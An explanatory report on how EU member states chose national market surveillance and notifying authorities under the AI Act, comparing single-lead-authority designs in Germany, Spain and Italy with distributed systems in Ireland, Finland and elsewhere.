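# National market surveillance authorities under the EU AI Act: how member states chose them

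## What member states had to do by August 2025, and how many did it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans some practices outright and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, meaning AI in regulated products such as medical devices or in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Chatbots and deepfakes have lighter transparency duties, and most other systems have few duties or none. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. National authorities do most of the remaining supervision, and each of the 27 member states had to choose its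 own.

### The authorities and their powers

The most important body is the market surveillance authority, an idea that comes from product safety law. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, national inspectors check toys, lifts, radios and other goods already on sale, and can order a maker to correct or withdraw those that break the rules. The AI Act extends this to AI systems already on the market or in use. According to the European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose fines. It must also accept a complaint from any person or company with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act.

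Authorities can access source code only for high-risk systems, and only after finding that the documents and data they already have are not enough to judge whether the system complies. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes these limits and a less obvious power to act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

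A notifying authority vets, approves and monitors the specialised testing and certification bodies that assess some high-risk AI systems before sale. It does not examine the AI systems itself. These outside assessments are required chiefly for certain biometric systems and for products that already need one under existing safety law. An approved body is called a "notified body". Under the Act, market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities are together called "national competent authorities".

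Each state must also make one of its market surveillance authorities the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. The Act says little about what this involves. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a study of how the 27 states were setting up their supervision, found only four mentions of the role in the Act. Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the work in more detail on its *Single Point of Contact* page. The agency collects the names and responsibilities of all the German authorities, sends them to the Commission and publishes them. It also relays information from the AI Office and files any reports that the other authorities do not file themselves. The role is mostly to pass on information, but complainants and foreign regulators will need it when they do not know which of a dozen bodies to contact.

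### What Article 70 required

Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority, at least one market surveillance authority and one contact point, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page. A single body may fill all these roles, and there is no upper limit on the number of authorities. The state must tell the Commission who the authorities are and what each one does, and must give them independence and adequate resources.

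Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, because the Act's chapter on governance began to apply that day. Article 70 explicitly sets that date only for publishing the authorities' contact details and sending the Commission a first report on their staff and finances.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds member states directly without being copied into national law. But it does not choose each country's authority or give that authority the power to inspect and fine. That usually takes a national law or decree, and designation means this legal act. A minister's announcement, a bill or an entry on a Commission list is not a designation. Much of the confusion over which states have complied comes from treating these as designations.

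On 25 June 2025 Roberto Viola, the Director-General in charge of the European Commission's digital department, signed a letter to all 27 member states, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In the letter, which was e-mailed the next morning as a "courtesy reminder", Viola asked for three things by 2 August: the authorities and the contact point, the report on resources, and the national rules on penalties.

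An annex contained much more detailed questions, including on the remit of each authority and the legal basis of its investigative powers. By default, the Act leaves AI inside a regulated product to that product's existing regulator, and AI in banks to the financial supervisor. A state that wanted a different arrangement had to justify it and explain how the bodies would coordinate. For AI in areas such as policing, migration and justice, the state had to show that its chosen authority was either the data protection authority or a body appointed under equivalent conditions. Other questions covered how the notifying authority would avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies it approves.

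Under the annex, a state without an adopted law on 2 August was also to list the steps taken and the steps remaining, give an expected date, and mention any political factors that might change it. A month later, on 28 July, Gross (2025), in *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, wrote to the states on behalf of the AI Office about working groups of the AI Board, the committee in which member states coordinate. States that had not finished designating their authorities were to send people provisionally from their "prospective" ones. By then, officials in Brussels apparently did not expect every state to finish on time.

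### How many complied

Most states missed the deadline. Pinto searched parliamentary, government and press websites to establish where each state stood on 23 July 2025, ten days before it. By then, 21 states had not submitted an implementing law to their parliaments. Thirteen of them were preparing one, and Pinto found no sign of a draft in the other eight. Pinto also counted 13 states that had not publicly said which authorities they would use, including France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Austria.

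The second figure is, if anything, too high. Pinto's other 14 states include Bulgaria, where the plan came from a minor party, and Germany, where it was an unofficial working document from before the federal election. By the deadline, only Denmark and Lithuania had designated their authorities in law. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Romania had bills in parliament, although Romania's did not cover the choice of authorities. Pinto relied on public documents, many of them machine-translated, and could have missed a decree. Pinto could find no implementing law for Cyprus, for instance, even though it had announced its authority and was among the first to notify the Commission.

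Ireland designated 15 authorities in September 2025, six weeks after the deadline. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said in *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025) that Ireland was among the first six states to do so. Italy's law took effect in October, Slovenia's in November and Finland's on 1 January 2026. In March 2026, Marcelin counted contact points for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's public list. The Commission had marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as still awaiting final national adoption.

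The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, keeps the best state-by-state record, a tracker on its AI Act website. In the update of 17 June 2026, it rated nine states "clear", meaning they had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Twelve were "partial", with a bill, an announcement or only one authority in place. Six were "unclear" and had designated neither authority. The table compares these ratings with the Commission's list as it stood in spring 2026.

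| Tracker rating, 17 June 2026 | States | Of these, on the Commission's list |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia | Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Slovenia (pending) |
| Partial (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden | Latvia, Luxembourg (pending), Spain (pending) |
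| Unclear (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece | None |

Germany's law followed in July 2026, bringing the total to ten by the tracker's measure. Several other bills were in progress at the time, including one that the lower house of the Polish parliament had passed on 11 June. No later count of compliant states appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the evidence supports little more than "at least ten of 27".

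### Why the counts disagree

The Commission's list and the tracker give similar totals, eight and nine, but only five states appear in both. The list still had a dash beside Denmark, whose law had been in force since August 2025, and Finland, whose law had been in force since January 2026. Hungary and Malta were also blank, and Slovenia was still marked "pending" months after its law took effect. The list may also have erred in the other direction, since it showed Latvia's contact point without any mark, while the Future of Life Institute knew only of a ministry report recommending that body.

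The gaps in the Commission's list are partly due to delay, because the Commission updates the page only after considering each state's notification. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), an overview dated 1 September 2026 from the ADAPT Centre in Ireland, also found that some authorities with a basis in national law or an official government decision had yet to appear in the Commission's portals. The list is therefore a poor guide to which states have complied, and a company that finds a dash beside a country should check national law before concluding that the country has no authority.

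The counts also differ because people count different things. Cabas Arráiz counts 72 bodies across the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities. That total doesn't show how many states have complied, since one state may have a dozen bodies. The database also names central bodies for Austria and Belgium, which the tracker had listed in June as having made no appointments.

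CMS goes furthest and puts the number of market surveillance authorities at around 2,000, including bodies like the Greek recycling agency. On this view the member states did comply, because they have all long had regulators for products such as toys, machinery and medical devices, and those regulators now supervise the AI inside them. This seems broadly right for AI in products, but no product regulator covers a hiring tool or a credit score, and having these regulators does not give a member state a contact point. Viola's letter also asked for the act that determined the designation, which suggests that the Commission does not read Article 70 this way.

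Even a "clear" rating can mislead, because a state can have authorities for some of the Act's rules and none for others. Denmark was one of the two states that met the deadline, but a year later the ministry responsible said it was still working on who would supervise the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, which had just begun to apply. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report of 6 August 2026, explains that the previous government's bill on supervision lapsed when the country held an election in March. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill in the coming parliamentary year.

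### Why so many were late

Pinto gives three causes of delay, with an example of each. In France, ministries and agencies disagreed for months over who would get which powers; the French press reported disputes over AI in democratic processes and in critical infrastructure. Luxembourg's government introduced a bill early, in December 2024, but parliament was still examining it when the deadline passed, and the tracker still listed it as a draft in June 2026. In Germany, the federal election of February 2025 interrupted the work.

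These explanations are plausible, though each is based on one country. In Germany, the election can account for only some months of the delay, since the cabinet did not adopt its draft until 10 February 2026, almost a year after the vote. The rest looks more like the result of the government's priorities and the lack of consequences for missing the deadline.

Whether the EU institutions were to blame for the delays is also disputed. In a 2025 open letter, *Keep AI Act National Implementation on Track*, 31 civil society organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi, argued that talk of postponing the Act had stalled work in member states and left the Act's prohibitions unenforced. They wanted the Commission to press governments to "pass implementing laws and designate and sufficiently resource national competent authorities", as quoted by Pinto.

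The EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. It became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk systems in listed uses such as employment, education and credit assessment had been due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the date is now 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. The case for delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, and neither were many of the authorities that would judge it, which made it hard for companies to prepare.

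That argument has some force for high-risk systems, but it is somewhat circular, because governments failed to name authorities on time and the lack of authorities then became a reason to give everybody more time. It also does not excuse missing the Article 70 deadline of 2 August 2025. The Omnibus did not change that date and amended only the article's paragraph on guidance for smaller companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026, also stayed the same, except for provisions with their own dates.

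The evidence is weak both for and against the idea that talk of delay caused the national delays. None of Pinto's three causes involves postponement, and 21 states had no bill in parliament four months before the Commission made its proposal. But rumours of a delay came before the proposal, and a busy ministry would have had good reason to wait. The organisations have a stronger case about the prohibitions, which are weak wherever no national body has the power to enforce them, whatever the reason. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not suspend them. Cooley, a law firm, notes that it added new ones.

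### What a missing authority means in practice

The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, and the Commission calls such complaints essential to enforcement, but without an authority people have nowhere to send them. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who comes across an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain, although the labelling rule is in force. That person might still turn to a data protection authority or a consumer body, but these would apply their own laws and might well find that the matter fell outside them.

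Companies still have to meet their duties without a national authority, but they have nobody to ask about the rules. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry complained to B.T. that businesses cannot put off compliance until the "coming parliamentary year", and so should be able to expect an authority that can administer the rules and give guidance on them. An ethics council made nearly the same complaint. A firm that breaks the rules benefits in the short term, since nobody at home can fine it under the Act. The benefit is smaller for a firm that sells across the EU, because an authority in Lithuania or Italy can still investigate a system on its own market.

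States without these authorities will face two further problems later. By 2 August 2027, each state's competent authorities must have at least one regulatory sandbox running, and a state without an authority has nobody to set one up. In a sandbox, companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. A testing body that wants to assess high-risk systems must also apply to the notifying authority in its own country, so where there is none, local firms will have to look abroad for an assessment. The new high-risk dates make this less urgent, but a new authority still needs time to recruit staff and approve testing bodies before those bodies can issue certificates.

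### Whether the Commission will go to court

The Commission warns on its page about market surveillance authorities that it may open an infringement procedure against a state that fails to designate them. The procedure begins with a letter of formal notice, moves on to a reasoned opinion if the state's reply does not satisfy the Commission, and can end before the Court of Justice of the EU. As of early December 2026, no case under Article 70 is publicly known.

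The Commission routinely opens cases against states that fail to appoint authorities under other EU laws. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported formal notices to 18 states, including France, Germany and Italy, for failing to appoint an authority under the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing that has applied since September 2023. On 19 November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), the Commission sent formal notices to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over missing authorities under the EU's deforestation law and gave them two months to reply. Bulgaria had named authorities for every commodity the law covers except rubber. If one missing commodity is enough for a formal notice, a state that has authorities for only some of the AI Act's rules could presumably receive one too.

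The four states in the deforestation case should have named their authorities by 30 December 2023, and the letters came almost three years later. A similar interval under the AI Act would put the first letters in summer 2028, about when the last of the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply.

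## One lead authority: Germany, Spain and Italy

Germany, Spain and Italy each chose one body to lead AI supervision. Germany chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates the electricity, gas, telecommunications, postal and railway networks. Spain created a new agency for AI. Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency and made a second existing agency the notifying authority. Other regulators keep part of the work, including a large part in Germany.

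### The argument for one authority

In March 2026 the German government sent the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, a bill to implement the AI Act, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). To supervise AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, the government preferred the Bundesnetzagentur to the federal data protection commissioner, who was an obvious candidate. It argued for concentrating supervision in one authority because the boundaries between several authorities are hard to draw, and companies and public bodies can end up with a different contact for each question.

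The authorities might also interpret the Act in different ways. The government saw this risk particularly with data protection authorities, because they concentrate on fundamental rights and, in its view, have no experience of product regulation. It also expected a shortage of AI specialists. Separate authorities would compete for them, and each would have to build its own expertise.

Industry mostly agreed. The KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of German AI companies, expected a specialised supervisor to enforce the rules uniformly and give companies legal certainty. In a summary for its members, it said start-ups and small firms would "finally" have a fixed contact. Kilian (2026), who represented the association at the Bundestag's expert hearing in March, also argued that effective enforcement needs uniform supervision. In its July press release *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, the association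 of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the concentration of market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur and called for capable authorities to be in place quickly.

The argument is strongest for software that isn't tied to one sector. A start-up that sells a hiring tool to hospitals, factories and shops would rather deal with one AI supervisor than with a separate regulator for each type of customer. But a lift maker already has a regulator that knows lifts, so a second one for the software inside would mean more bureaucracy.

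The German bill leaves AI in products with the authorities that already supervise those products. The government argued that any other arrangement would create duplicate structures at companies' expense. It also argued for concentrating supervision in the same document. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different companies.

### How the German law passed

By most accounts, the federal cabinet adopted the draft on 10 February 2026, but Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a press release from the digital industry association, gives the date as 11 February. The law is called KI-MIG, short for a German title that means roughly "AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act". On 13 February the government sent the draft as especially urgent to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the 16 federal states.

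The Länder wanted supervision to be more concentrated than the government did. In its opinion of 27 March, included in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), the Bundesrat asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in regulated products as well, which the Act permits, and called the principle of "one authority, one product" misguided in this case. It also asked the government to consider having one federal body enforce all the Act's prohibitions. A further proposal would have let each Land transfer the supervision of its own public bodies to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty.

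The Länder had a financial interest in handing over the work, but their reasons for wanting to do so were largely the same as the government's: specialists are scarce, and parallel authorities may apply the same rules differently.

The German government considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty with the Länder, but rejected it mainly because, according to the bill, the process could not finish within the implementation deadline. That was an odd reason to give in March 2026, seven months after the deadline had passed. The decision itself is easier to defend, because a treaty would have meant more delay in a country that still had no authority.

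The Bundestag's digital committee finished its work on 10 June. Its report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), records several additions by the governing parties, including a joint committee of federal and Länder authorities and two reviews of the new structure. The committee kept the exceptions for products, finance and the Länder.

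The conservative CDU/CSU praised the bill for pooling expertise and using existing structures. The right-wing AfD complained that it divided responsibility among six federal authorities and 16 in the Länder, and the Greens said it lacked clear responsibilities. Even the governing parties, in their accompanying resolution, described a "one-stop shop" as a goal still to pursue.

The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June. That day Bitkom welcomed the certainty about who is responsible for what (*Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, 2026). On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026) decided not to call for mediation, which would have delayed the law. The president signed it on 22 July, and it took effect on 29 July, the day after publication.

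### What the Bundesnetzagentur does, and what others keep

The final text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority for every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. The table shows the main assignments.

| AI system | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Anything not assigned elsewhere, such as a private employer's hiring tool | Bundesnetzagentur |
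| High-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and other listed products | The product's existing federal or Länder authority |
| AI directly connected with regulated financial business | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, or whichever other body supervises the firm |
| AI that public bodies of the Länder provide or use | Authorities chosen under each Land's law |
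| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Authorities chosen under each Land's law |
| AI in federal tax administration | Bundesnetzagentur, but only with the Finance Ministry's agreement |

The exception for the Länder covers state schools and universities, and it takes precedence over the chamber's responsibility for policing. If a Land's police force uses a high-risk system, an authority of that Land supervises the use. Most German police officers work for the Länder, so the chamber will probably deal mainly with federal bodies and private suppliers.

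In tax administration, if the Bundesnetzagentur and the Finance Ministry cannot agree in time, the case passes to the ministry. By contrast, one late amendment gave the Bundesnetzagentur oversight of AI used by insurance brokers, mortgage brokers and similar intermediaries.

The Bundesnetzagentur is also Germany's single point of contact and central complaints office. It runs a centre that coordinates the other authorities and shares expertise with them. It must operate at least one regulatory sandbox, and it publishes guidance, especially for small firms and start-ups. It also keeps a confidential register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure.

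Companies that want to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox need approval from the authority responsible for the system. If they hear nothing within 30 days, they may treat the test as approved. The KI Bundesverband liked this rule, although it means an overloaded authority could approve a test without looking at it.

Germany divides the role of notifying authority among several bodies. Existing product authorities keep it in their own fields. The Federal Office for Information Security holds it for biometric systems until Germany names its supervisor under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. As recently as June 2026, the Future of Life Institute expected the Bundesnetzagentur to become notifying authority too.

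Germany divided both the notifying role and market surveillance, whereas *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that the 14 national plans available in July 2025 tended to divide market surveillance but centralise the notifying role.

### The Bundesnetzagentur's first months

On 29 July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was taking on its central role immediately. Four days later the Act's transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes began to apply. Because the high-risk rules do not yet apply, the agency can at first enforce little beyond the transparency rules and the prohibitions. It also has to set up a complaints system and a sandbox.

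The first report the law requires is the chamber's report to the Bundestag on its work in 2026, due by 31 March 2027. It need not cover the rest of the agency. The government must then review the whole structure by late January 2028, 18 months after the law's entry into force. The first of the postponed high-risk rules will have applied for only about eight weeks by then, which is too short to show whether dividing the work this way is effective. The second review, due by July 2029, should be more informative.

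### How much Germany has concentrated

Anyone with a complaint needs only one address, the Bundesnetzagentur, which must forward the complaint to the right authority and tell the sender which one it is. An authority that receives a complaint directly and handles it must send the Bundesnetzagentur a copy. The agency should therefore see complaints from the whole country and could notice, for example, that the same product is causing trouble in several Länder.

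A company in Germany may still answer to more than one authority. The Bundesrat gave the example of a bank, which would answer to BaFin for the AI that checks its customers' creditworthiness and to the Bundesnetzagentur for AI unrelated to its financial business. The Bundesrat thought it unclear which of the two would supervise AI used in risk management or personnel, because the law requires a "direct" connection with the regulated activity. It wanted BaFin to supervise all of a bank's AI, but the final law kept the word "direct".

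DIHK (2026), which represents Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, called the bill's surveillance structures partly opaque. Parliament later amended the bill to require the Bundesnetzagentur to list the authorities on its website, but the list helps a company only once it knows which category its system belongs to.

A single interpretation is even less assured. The coordination centre is supposed to work towards uniform answers on legal questions that affect several sectors. It helps other authorities with difficult decisions when they ask, and the Bundestag committee described its recommendations on how to test systems as non-binding. The law does not allow it to overrule a Land authority or BaFin.

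The Länder develop tax software jointly, with one Land writing a program that all of them use. The Bundesrat warned that up to 16 authorities might assess the same program and reach different conclusions. It proposed that the finding of the authority in the Land that developed the program should apply everywhere, but the final law does not include this rule.

The centre pools some scarce expertise, but the Länder still need their own staff. By the bill's estimate, about two-thirds of the yearly administrative cost would fall on them and their municipalities. Germany has concentrated complaints, advice and coordination, while many decisions remain with other authorities. This may be a good design, but it is closer to the distributed model than the phrase "central authority" suggests.

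### Spain: an agency without a finished law

Spain moved earliest, setting up the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA) in 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. The Future of Life Institute describes AESIA as an autonomous agency of the ministry for digital transformation. It is Spain's single point of contact and one of several market surveillance authorities, alongside sector regulators. A draft law would make the Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence the notifying authority.

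The Commission's list still marked Spain as pending in spring 2026, probably because Spain had not yet passed its law. The law was still a draft in the tracker's update of 17 June 2026. Companies can check Spain's official gazette to see whether it has passed since then.

### Italy and Cyprus: two agencies or one

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, makes the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) the notifying authority. The tracker lists a Danish law that took effect two months earlier, so its description of Italy as the first EU country to pass a national law implementing the Act needs qualification.

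In Italy, AgID approves the testing bodies and ACN investigates the AI systems. This split avoids a conflict of interest, whether or not the legislature intended it to. If a testing body wrongly certified a biometric system, an agency that had approved that body and also had to investigate the system might be reluctant to expose its own mistake. The drawback is that a second agency needs some of the same specialists, which is the problem the German government wanted to avoid.

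ACN's remit is probably narrower than its title suggests, because financial supervisors remain responsible for AI in their own sector by default. In Italy, those supervisors are the Bank of Italy, Consob for securities markets and Ivass for insurance.

Cyprus gave all three roles to its Commissioner of Communications, which on paper is the purest lead-authority model in the EU. This makes sense for a small country with few specialists. But the same default rules for products and finance apply there, so the Commissioner will not supervise everything unless Cyprus has chosen to depart from them.

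### Whether a new agency starts faster

The evidence so far favours existing regulators. All nine states that the tracker rated "clear" in June 2026 relied on authorities or ministers they already had, while Spain, which created a new agency for the purpose, was rated only "partial". Several states turned to their telecoms regulators. Cyprus and Lithuania made theirs the market surveillance authority, Slovenia gave its own a leading role, and the Czech Republic, Portugal and Romania planned something similar.

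Poland's status was also "partial". Its bill creates a Commission on Development and Safety of AI as market surveillance authority and contact point, and makes the Minister of Digitalisation the notifying authority. The lower house passed the bill on 11 June 2026, the same day the Bundestag passed the German law. Seven weeks later, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur could start work with a president, offices and staff already in place.

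The Polish bill was awaiting approval by the upper house on 17 June, the date of the latest available record. Once such a law is in force, a new commission still has to appoint its members and hire staff.

Choosing an existing regulator doesn't guarantee speed, however. Germany chose one and was still almost a year late. Belgium, which also expected to rely mainly on its telecoms regulator, had appointed nobody by June 2026. Most of these countries were waiting for their government or parliament to act, and the type of agency made little difference to how long that took.

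A purpose-built agency may also do better later on. By December 2027, when the high-risk rules for listed uses begin to apply, AESIA will have had four years to recruit and train staff, though it can use them only if Spain has given it the necessary powers.

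## Many existing regulators: Ireland and other distributed systems

Ireland gave market surveillance to regulators it already had. The Central Bank supervises AI in finance, the Health Products Regulatory Authority supervises it in medical devices, and a new office coordinates all the regulators involved. Finland has a similar system in force, and the Dutch and French governments have proposed similar ones.

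### What sector regulators bring

A program that reads X-rays and misses tumours is a faulty medical device, whatever the technology behind it. To judge it, an inspector needs to know how hospitals use such devices, how often doctors catch the errors and what tests the manufacturer should have run. A medical device regulator employs people who know these things. They may need help with the AI, but the staff of an AI agency would have to learn about medicine, banking and lifts.

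The Irish government reasoned similarly. According to the Irish Computer Society's *Ireland's new Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), it chose existing bodies because their experience of each sector makes them better able to oversee compliance. Companies also keep a supervisor they know, and the state doesn't have to build a large new agency.

The law firm CMS goes further, arguing that a single authority for everything is impossible because AI is or soon will be in every sector, and nobody can regulate banks any longer without regulating the AI they use. That is an overstatement, since the Act would let a state concentrate far more supervision in one authority than any large state has. But a state that did so would often create the duplicate supervision that the German government wanted to avoid.

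The Act assigns some supervision to existing regulators. Under Article 74(3), the authority that supervises a product under an EU safety law listed in the Act, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, also supervises any high-risk AI in it. Under Article 74(6), financial supervisors cover high-risk AI that banks and other financial institutions sell or use in direct connection with their financial services. The European Commission treats both rules as defaults, so a member state may choose a different authority in appropriate circumstances if it ensures that the authorities coordinate.

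These defaults apply in Germany, Italy and Cyprus too, so the two models can look nearly identical for products and finance. They differ mainly over AI that had no obvious regulator before, such as hiring tools, exam software and chatbots. The argument from experience is weaker for these uses, although a labour regulator that knows how employers recruit may still be a better choice than a telecoms regulator.

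### Ireland's authorities

The Irish government announced its 15 authorities in September 2025, but the legal designation came earlier. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, signed the Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025), known as Statutory Instrument 366, on 25 July 2025, eight days before the deadline. Like Denmark and Lithuania, Ireland therefore designated its authorities in time.

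The regulations made the minister the single point of contact and assigned each listed type of product to a market surveillance authority. The table shows other important roles.

| Body | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Central Bank of Ireland | Market surveillance of AI in regulated financial services |
| Data Protection Commission | Market surveillance of high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections |
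| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Market surveillance and notifying authority for medical devices |
| Commission for Communications Regulation | Notifying authority for radio equipment |
| Minister for Transport | Notifying authority for recreational craft and cableways |
| Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Notifying authority for most other listed products, such as toys, lifts and machinery |

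Ireland put its data protection authority in charge of overseeing AI used in policing and migration, an option the German government rejected. It also let its medical device regulator both approve the testing bodies and oversee the devices they certify, a combination Italy avoided.

Sources disagree on how many of the 15 bodies do market surveillance. The Future of Life Institute says all 15 do, while the Irish Computer Society counted 13 in February 2026. The lower figure is more plausible because some bodies may be on the list only as notifying authorities.

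The September announcement may also have included authorities that the law had not yet designated. In a Euronews report, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*, Kroet (2025) named five of the 15: the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the Health and Safety Authority and Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator. But the July regulations designate market surveillance authorities only for listed products, finance, and the policing and justice group, and a media regulator does not clearly fit any of these.

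### The AI Office of Ireland

The AI Office of Ireland, or Oifig IS na hÉireann, has existed since 31 July 2026, two days before the government's target date. The law that established it passed quickly. Lynch and Davis (2026) told members of parliament in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* that the government had published the bill on 19 June for a first main debate on 24 June. The committee that had held hearings on an earlier outline had not yet published its report. The president signed the law on 21 July.

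On 30 July the government named Paul Byrne, previously an executive director at the Medical Council, as the first chief executive of the AI Office of Ireland. The office's main task is to coordinate the other authorities, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). A chairperson and six board members followed in August, according to the department's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026).

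The Irish parliament's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* sets out the office's powers and duties. The office took over from the minister as single point of contact. It supports joint investigations, helps the other authorities find technical and legal expertise, and must set up a forum where they exchange information. It may run regulatory sandboxes. It must also keep a register of prohibited AI practices and serious incidents in Ireland, which could become the only combined record of such problems across the country.

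The sector authorities have the power to investigate and punish. Their officers can enter premises, demand records, order a company to stop and seize unsafe products. *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, is therefore misleading when it calls the office the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland.

The office's role as contact point had a legal problem from the start, because Article 70 requires the contact point to be a market surveillance authority. The government's outline of February 2026 gave the office that status, but the bill did not. William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026), another law firm's briefing, warned in June that Ireland would not comply with Article 70 unless this changed. Parliament then passed the bill without amendment. According to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), the government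 intended to solve the problem with a separate statutory instrument.

Ireland's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* designate "further bodies" as market surveillance authorities from 31 July 2026. The summary by the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment doesn't name them. The AI Office is probably one, but a company that needs to know would need to check the regulations themselves.

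A distributed system can also have several procedures for imposing fines, and William Fry describes three in Ireland. Most authorities refer a case to an independent adjudicator, and the fine takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. The Central Bank uses its existing procedure, and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission has a new one. The maximum fine is the same under all three, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches, but two companies that break the same rule could face quite different proceedings.

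The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the Act into operation except for two paragraphs of the definition of "applicable market surveillance authority" in the part on adjudication. Some authorities presumably could not yet use the adjudication procedure. The government planned a second law for autumn 2026, partly to take account of the Digital Omnibus.

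### Finland, the Netherlands and France

Finland assigned market surveillance to existing bodies rather than a new office. Under Law 1377/2025, in force since 1 January 2026, these bodies include the Energy Authority, the Medicines Agency and the transport and communications agency, Traficom, which is also the contact point. The four notifying authorities are Traficom, the Medicines Agency and two ministries.

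The Dutch government published a draft law in April 2026 that would give ten sector authorities both market surveillance and the notifying role. Two of them, the Data Protection Authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), would coordinate, with the RDI as the contact point. Shared coordination seems risky because it leaves open who decides when the two disagree, but it combines expertise in fundamental rights with technical expertise.

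In France, a draft law would extend the powers of existing authorities to AI. The DGCCRF, the directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, would coordinate them and act as the contact point. The Dutch and French laws were still drafts according to the Future of Life Institute's update of 17 June 2026.

Of the four countries, only Ireland has created a new body to coordinate its regulators. The office has a board, a chief executive and staff, so the claim that a distributed system needs no new agency is only partly true there. A dedicated office has no sector of its own to favour and can focus entirely on coordination. Traficom has to fit coordination around its other work, but it was already operating when it took on the role.

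The labels for these systems are not reliable. Cabas Arráiz classes 67% of 30 European countries as "federated", meaning that several sector authorities share enforcement. That group includes Italy but not the Netherlands, which counts as centralised even though the ten authorities in its draft suggest otherwise.

### One company with three products

Suppose a company sells an AI diagnostic device to hospitals, a credit-scoring system to banks and a hiring tool to private employers. All three are likely to be high-risk systems.

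| Product | Ireland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic device | Health Products Regulatory Authority | The existing medical device authority, federal or Land |
| Credit scoring used by banks | Central Bank of Ireland | BaFin, or whichever other body supervises the bank |
| Hiring tool | None named in the 2025 regulations; possibly one added in July 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur |

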